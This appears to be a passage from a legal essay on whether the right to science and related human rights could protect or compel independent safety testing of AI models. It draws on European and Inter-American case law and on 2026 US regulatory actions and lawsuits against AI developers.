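*Gillberg v. Sweden* (2012) illustrates the limit of enforcement. A professor refused to let two outside critics see the files of a study of children with attention disorders, even after Swedish courts ordered access. He was convicted, and the European Court held that he had no right under the Convention to refuse. The critics won access because the files belonged to a public university and were public documents under Swedish law, unlike an AI developer's files.

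The rights to life and private life can cover dangers that companies create. In *Guerra v. Italy* (1998), people living near a chemical factory complained that the authorities had not told them about the risk of an accident. The Court found that Italy had violated their right to private and family life. In *Öneryıldız v. Turkey* (2004), a methane explosion at a rubbish tip killed 39 people after experts had warned the authorities of the danger. The Court found a violation of the right to life and emphasised the public's right to information about dangerous activities. These rulings are a good basis for claims by people at risk, but a state could comply with them by inspecting the danger itself and telling the public.

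| Right | What it would do for Marta | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Expression | Protect her paper from censorship or heavy damages | Running the tests is not obviously expression |
| Information | Help her obtain results that a public body already holds | It does not reach a developer's private files |
| Life and private life | Support a claim that the state must investigate a serious danger | The claim belongs to the people at risk, and officials could do the investigating |
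| Science | Protect her choice of methods as well as her paper, and support public funding | The Committee's views are not binding, and few cases explain the right |

Marta's lawyer should therefore rely first on freedom of expression if someone tries to stop her paper. The right to science would add most in a dispute about the testing. A judge who thinks of a jailbreak only as speech, or only as a breach of contract, may miss its purpose, which is to test whether the safeguards work.

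The right to science can also strengthen another right. The Italian couple cited *Artavia Murillo v. Costa Rica* (2012), in which the Inter-American Court of Human Rights ruled against Costa Rica's ban on in vitro fertilisation. The court relied on the rights to private life and to found a family, and held that the right to benefit from scientific progress included access to the medical technology needed to exercise them. The judgment was binding, and Costa Rica eventually ended the ban. Patients seeking independent testing of a medical AI system could combine the rights to health and science in the same way.

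### What regulators and litigants use in the United States

American regulators and campaigners cannot use the Covenant against developers, so they have mostly turned to consumer protection law. The First Amendment would protect Marta's paper from government censorship, but it would not prevent the company from suspending her account.

**The Federal Trade Commission.** The FTC enforces a federal ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. In October 2026 it demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic (Curi, *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*, Axios, 2026). CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) also describes the investigation as a consumer protection matter. According to Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026), each demand ran to more than 50 pages and covered security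 incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. On 26 October the agency also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives (Curi, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, 2026).

The FTC could obtain internal records that no outside scientist can demand. It will probably keep most of them confidential, and its lawyers will be looking for harm to consumers, not answers to scientific questions. However, consumer law can help enforce a developer's promises. If a company falsely told customers that independent experts had full access to its models, and this influenced what they bought, the FTC might treat the statement as deceptive. A company that promised nothing would not face that claim.

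**State attorneys general.** Florida sued OpenAI and Sam Altman on 1 June 2026 under the state's Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act. The law firm Faegre Drinker says Florida alleges that OpenAI launched ChatGPT deceptively and disregarded safety warnings. Eight more attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October, according to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). They too allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe when it was not.

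In these cases, independent research like Marta's study could help a state prove that a safety claim was false. A lawsuit may also help researchers by bringing internal documents into the public record. But the attorneys general choose which documents to seek, and a settlement can keep many of them secret.

**Public Citizen and others.** On 12 November 2026, four nonprofit groups sued in San Francisco, asking a judge to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business from developing or deploying new AI models, according to Swenson (2026), in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*. Public Citizen, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI*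 (2026) reports that the practices they challenge include AI systems that improve themselves and the development of superintelligence.

California law also has a victim requirement. Private plaintiffs under the Unfair Competition Law must have lost money or property because of the practice they challenge, so the groups will have to show more than concern for humanity. The law also lets plaintiffs rely on violations of other laws, but an unratified treaty is unlikely to count. The freeze the groups are asking for might protect the public from new models, but it would not give researchers access to any existing model, which is what Marta wants.

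### Whether an unenforced right is idle

O'Neill holds that a right is empty if nobody can say who owes what to whom. A sceptic could add that a right has no practical effect if nobody can make the duty-bearer act, and could cite the record of the right to science as evidence. Neither the EU law that gives researchers access to platform data nor the Illinois law that requires audits of AI developers is based on that right. The Committee is short of money and time, and in its most relevant decision on research it rejected the claim without considering the substance. At the Committee's meeting with states in February 2026, one speaker warned it against interpreting the Covenant broadly.

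Boggio and Romano answer that people have to use the right before anyone can know what it requires. They argue that waiting for scholars to settle its content would only delay its realisation, and that complaints and campaigns can help define it. Romano has an interest in this view, having represented the couple in *S.C. and G.P. v. Italy*. Still, the case gives their argument some support. The science claim failed, but the Committee explained what evidence would have made part of it admissible, so a researcher can now prepare a better complaint.

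No court or committee is likely to order American developers to give researchers access to their systems on the basis of the right to science. Researchers have better prospects of challenging laws and judgments that punish research, because courts in Spain and Germany can already enforce constitutional protections that resemble Article 15(3).

Researchers can also use the right before a law exists. Italy's Constitutional Court left the conflict over embryo research to parliament, and courts may well do the same with access to AI models. In a parliamentary debate, researchers can cite General Comment 25 to ask that a bill limit contract terms that block publication, that any security exception meet the Article 4 test, and that outsiders as well as officials have a chance to study the systems. A government may reject these demands, but if its country has ratified the Covenant, it cannot fairly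 dismiss them as the researchers' private wishes.

If Spain then passed a safe harbour for good-faith testing, Marta could rely on that law in an ordinary court without mentioning the Covenant. The right to science would matter again if a later government wanted to repeal the law, because the repeal would probably count as a backward step, which Spain would have to justify to the Committee.
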